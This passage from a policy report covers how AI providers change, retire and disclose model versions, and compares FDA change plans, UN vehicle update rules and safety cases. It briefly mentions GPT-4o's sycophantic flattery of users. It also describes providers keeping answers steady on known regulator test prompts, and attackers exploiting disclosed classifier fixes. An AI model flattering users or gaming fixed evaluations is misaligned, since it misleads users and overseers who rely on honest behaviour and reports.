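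If the clinic waits until the last day to switch, it also can't go back to the old model, which will no longer be available. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that models awaiting retirement are likely to be less reliable than active ones. The clinic would do better to test a new version soon after its release, while the old one will still be available for months, than to wait for a retirement notice.

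Providers have reasons to retire models. Each model they keep running occupies hardware and needs maintenance. In the email in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gives better reliability and simpler model selection as its aims. Some old models also have faults that a provider should not preserve.

GPT-4o shows how these reasons can conflict with users' reliance. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, although *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business customers could use it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because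 GPT-4o was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That is a serious argument for retiring GPT-4o, but not for doing so without notice, which also denied people who used it for ordinary work the chance to compare it with its replacement.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This would let it bring a model back or study its past behaviour. The commitment does not give customers access to retired models, so a clinic whose pinned version has been retired still has to migrate.

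### Running the model oneself

A clinic or vendor can avoid the forced retirement of a model by downloading one with open weights and running it on its own servers. Renting an open-weight model from a host is not enough, because the host can still retire it. Snowflake's retirement list for 1 May 2026 also included OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. But customers could download those weights and run them elsewhere, which they could not do with Claude Opus 4.

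Whoever runs the server can freeze the weights, system prompt and serving software. They can also turn on batch-invariant arithmetic and read the model's log-probabilities to check directly whether anything has changed.

The cost per note depends mainly on the size of the model and how many notes it processes. A model with 120 billion weights, stored in four bits each, needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one large data-centre GPU. If the clinic rents such a GPU around the clock at $2 an hour, it pays about $1,460 a month. With 1,000 notes a month, that is $1.46 a note, not counting a spare machine. A vendor serving hundreds of clinics could spread the cost over far more notes.

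Staff may cost more than hardware. Someone has to secure the server, repair it and install patches. A patch to the serving software can change the model's arithmetic, so the clinic should rerun its test suite after each one. The clinic would also have to find and correct faults that a provider might have fixed, and it might have to accept a less capable model.

Even if the clinic freezes everything, its work will keep changing. Doctors will prescribe drugs that came onto the market after the model was trained, and staff will have to explain those drugs in the prompt, which is another change to test.

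## Disclosure rules and approval of changes

Most clinics will go on renting their AI systems, so they will depend largely on the provider to tell them about changes. Governments can require providers to disclose changes, or to get approval before making them, as makers of medical devices and cars already must for many updates. With disclosure, a clinic would know when to rerun its notes. Requiring approval gives a regulator the chance to stop a bad update before it affects any patient, but it can also delay good ones.

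### What providers disclose

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, on how openly companies handle changes. The questions include whether customers can pin a version, how much notice they get before the company withdraws it, and whether the company's safety report names the version it tested. The nine companies that offer their own models through an API averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere (22), Anthropic (20) and Google (18). Meta scored lowest with 8.

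| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes safety test results as figures | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the system they use is the one it tested | 0 |

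Most of these companies test their models and publish a good deal about the results, but outsiders have no way to match those results to the system they are using. Abraham and Bucknall call what is missing a chain of custody, the term courts use for the record of who has held a piece of evidence.

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study, with a 40-page system card from OpenAI that gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not link either name to a snapshot, so an auditor can't tell which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic comes closer to making this link by stating that it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Even then, customers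 have to trust the provider that the model named in an API response has the same weights, system prompt and classifiers that the provider tested.

Customers who use an alias get less information about model changes. DeepSeek listed its changes to the model behind deepseek-chat in public release notes, but the name gave customers no sign of them. Google's cloud service has aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically moves requests for older Llama models to newer ones. Customers who read these policies at least know that the model behind a name can change. Chatbot users can't check a snapshot name, because none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

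The same model name can also refer to different systems at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI publishes the format in which it serves each model. It discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the format it uses for the same weights.

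Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files themselves. Changing a single bit of the files produces a different code. An evaluator who notes the hash can come back months later and request exactly the version she tested. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that providers could identify their models this precisely but mostly choose not to. Customers must still trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. The hash also covers only the files used to calculate it, so a classifier running on a separate server could change without affecting the code.

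### Permission to test

Outsiders can run their own tests to learn some of what companies don't disclose, but terms of service may forbid this. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which a company could interpret as covering benchmarks. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

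These clauses are probably not a risk to a clinic that checks its own summaries, because it isn't building a rival model. They are a greater risk to researchers who publish comparisons, especially those who work for a competitor. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing done for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

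One person scored all the companies on the scorecard. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. Small differences in rank are therefore unreliable. Rank also depends on the measure used. Cohere is second by points but first by percentage, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The zeros are more reliable, since the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them. The researchers used only public evidence, so a company with excellent internal records could still score badly.

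### Deciding which changes to disclose

A rule that providers must disclose "material" changes leaves them to decide what is material. OpenAI did not announce the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the vague word with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- The capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or adds a dangerous ability. The provider then has to repeat its full safety evaluation.
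- The drift trigger applies when answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold, whatever the cause. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- The component trigger applies when the provider changes a part of the system such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing, the tools or the reasoning budget. The provider then has to log the change within a fixed time.

Under the component trigger, Claude Code's users would have known when in April 2026 Anthropic added a word limit to the system prompt. The memory bug from the same spring is harder to cover because the proposed list of components does not include how software handles a conversation's history, and prompts sent in fresh sessions would not have set off the drift trigger.

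A provider that knows which prompts the regulator will use could also keep its answers to those prompts steady while others change. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a private set, though they don't expect either to solve the problem completely. The component trigger is less exposed to this problem because the duty depends on what the provider did, not on how the system scored. But outsiders can't see most components, so that trigger needs honest reporting or an auditor with access.

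The thresholds are another likely source of dispute. Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative ones and expect providers to resist the cost, the extra audits and the loss of flexibility. A drift threshold would also have to allow for run-to-run variation. If the threshold were too low, providers would report changes that never happened, and customers would learn to ignore the reports.

### Approving a plan for future changes

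US makers of medical devices generally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its device every few months could therefore have to apply repeatedly. A December 2022 law let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again.

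The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan for an AI device:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how it should affect performance, how often updates will come and whether all hospitals will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
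2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement.

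In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and its maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a fixed margin of the original's. If it passes, the maker installs it, updates the label and informs users. If it fails, the maker looks for the cause. The maker may test again if the cause was unrelated to the plan, but otherwise it records the failure and does not install the update.

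The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Suppose the original monitor detects 95% of emergencies, and a new version may score at most two percentage points below the version it is compared with. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could bring sensitivity down to 85%. If each version is also compared with the original, the lowest acceptable sensitivity stays at 93% however many updates there are.

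A plan of this kind can still allow negative flips. Out of 1,000 emergencies, the original might detect 950 and the new version 945, which is well within the margin. But the new version could miss 40 of the emergencies the original detected and detect 35 others. The FDA asks makers to tell users about differences in performance, but a maker can describe the new misses only if it has compared the two versions case by case.

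Changes outside the plan usually need a new application. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't use the plan to add this to the device's approved uses, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of an app that helps health professionals assess skin lesions would need a new application before offering it to patients. Even a planned change needs a new application if the maker departs from the agreed method, for example by judging new ventilator software against a different reference standard. If a maker ignores its plan, the FDA may seize the device.

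Makers have begun to use such plans. One did so to update Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The maker also had to check that the new version did not perform meaningfully worse than the previous one in particular groups of patients. That check would reveal flips concentrated in one group, but not those scattered among individuals.

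Most AI medical devices have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), so their makers have to apply again for each significant change or leave the model as it is. The FDA had authorised over 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. The FDA did not finish its guidance until December of that year, which may partly explain the low figure. But a later study, reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most makers of AI devices do not use the plans, and its researchers called this a missed opportunity. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models, and others may find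 the work too expensive. Lawyers quoted by Eglovitch (2025) in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* warned companies not to underestimate the time it takes.

### How car makers account for updates

Car makers can send new software to a vehicle long after selling it. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, mainly regulates the maker's procedures for doing this. A maker needs a certificate for its update management system before a new type of vehicle can get approval under the regulation. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the approval authority can check the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate.

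*UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's unofficial copy of the original text, requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions before and after each update, with hashes or similar codes for checking them. It must be able to tell the user beforehand what will change and afterwards whether the installation worked. If a wireless update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

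Officials enforce these rules by auditing the maker's management system and interviewing the people involved, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority for vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a revision that the UN forum responsible for the regulation adopted in November 2025. The revision requires makers to have a software identification number for every type approval that they assess during an update, unless they plan no updates for that part of the vehicle.

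A provider of language models could keep a similar register, which would supply much of what Abraham and Bucknall found missing. The clinic's vendor could look up what had changed on the day the summaries got worse. But car makers can also ask whether an update affects the brakes or the steering, because separate regulations set requirements for each. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of functions and required results. A hash would show that the provider had replaced the weights, but not whether the new ones handle allergies differently.

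### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case, unlike a register, sets out the owner's structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator must review the safety case thoroughly at least every five years, and the regulator must accept any material revision before it takes effect.

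The summariser's vendor might argue as follows. The model omits an allergy from at most one summary in 100. A separate program catches 90% of these omissions, and doctors notice half of the rest. An omission therefore gets past everyone in about one summary in 2,000:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

If the vendor replaces the model, it has to check both figures again. The second could change even if the first does not, because the new model may omit allergies in ways that the program was not built to recognise. If the new model omits allergies as often as the old one but the program catches only half of its omissions, one summary in 400 will contain an omission that nobody notices, five times as many as before.

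Writing the argument down helps the vendor see which evidence an update puts in doubt. With a learned model, much of the evidence may be in doubt at once, because nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours have stayed the same. The method also works only if the vendor knows that something has changed. If the model's provider updated it silently, the document would look as convincing as before, but parts of its evidence would describe the earlier version.

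### What general AI law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's approach. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

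The clinic can't rely on these rules yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law, including many medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged, which would keep behaviour stable but could discourage useful improvements.

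Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must keep technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on their models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall object that such a threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning. Changing the system prompt or the routing requires no training.

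California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, so it can exclude a capable model that took less computing to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer can choose a lenient standard but must publish it, so outsiders can see whether the developer keeps to it.

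New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including the requirement to publish a report on substantially modified models. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Both state laws are mainly about catastrophes. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A change that made summaries omit more allergies would probably not lead to a report in either state. The FDA may not be involved either, because US law excludes some software from its definition of a medical device, and that may include tools that only summarise notes. For now, the clinic's best protection is a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes.

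### The cost of delay

If changes need approval in advance, a faulty system can stay in use while its repair waits for review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, warns that regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements unless makers have well-designed change plans.

A simple model shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose that a share q of updates are harmful, that the rest are helpful, and that both kinds have effects of the same size. Approval delays every helpful update by d days. Without approval, a harmful update would run for h days before someone noticed and removed it. If reviewers catch every harmful update, approval prevents more harm than it causes when

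q × h > (1 − q) × d.

If one update in ten is harmful and review takes 90 days, approval is worthwhile only if harmful updates would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 810 days. With a one-week review, the threshold is 63 days. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within three days, so on these assumptions even a week's review would have done more harm than good. A rise in omitted allergies could easily go unnoticed for longer than 63 days. Approval is less worthwhile because real reviewers will miss some harmful updates, but more worthwhile when a harmful update could kill people.

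Regulators can reduce the delay without giving up review. They can agree on tests with providers in advance, as in the FDA's plans, so that any change that passes can go ahead without a wait. They could also let providers make urgent repairs and report them afterwards, or return to an approved version without asking. The FDA already suggests that makers consider whether they need criteria and a plan for going back to an earlier version.

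### What attackers could learn

Disclosure is faster than approval, but it can help attackers get around a safeguard. If a provider announces that it has changed a classifier because a certain trick got past it, attackers can try the trick on any host that still runs the old version. A full description of the new classifier could also help them find its weaknesses.

This is a good reason to withhold some details, but a weak one to hide that a change took place. The clinic needs to know the date and which part of the system changed, but not the wording that sets off a filter. Regulators can receive the rest in confidence. UN Regulation 156, for example, requires makers to explain confidentially how they protect software identification numbers from tampering, and the FDA lets makers leave trade secrets out of public summaries. An outside researcher still could not check whether the new safeguard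 works, so someone with confidential access would have to.

### Narrow devices and general assistants

Change plans suit the intensive-care monitor because it has a single use and its maker can measure sensitivity and false alarms. A plan has to keep the device within its intended use, but a general assistant may write a sonnet, correct a program and discuss a patient's medicines in the same hour. New versions also tend to gain abilities that nobody listed beforehand. In the FDA's example, the monitor that learned to predict instability would need a new application, which suggests that assistants would often need one too. A plan broad enough to cover every such change would hardly restrict the provider, while a short list of specific changes would cover few real updates.

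The summariser is a narrower product, even though it runs on a general model. Its vendor could agree with the clinic to switch to a newer model only if the new one omits no more allergies than the original on 3,000 notes, gets every dose right and does no worse for elderly patients. The provider of the underlying model would have to keep the old version available during the tests and disclose changes to the layers around the weights, but it would not have to predict everything its next version might do.
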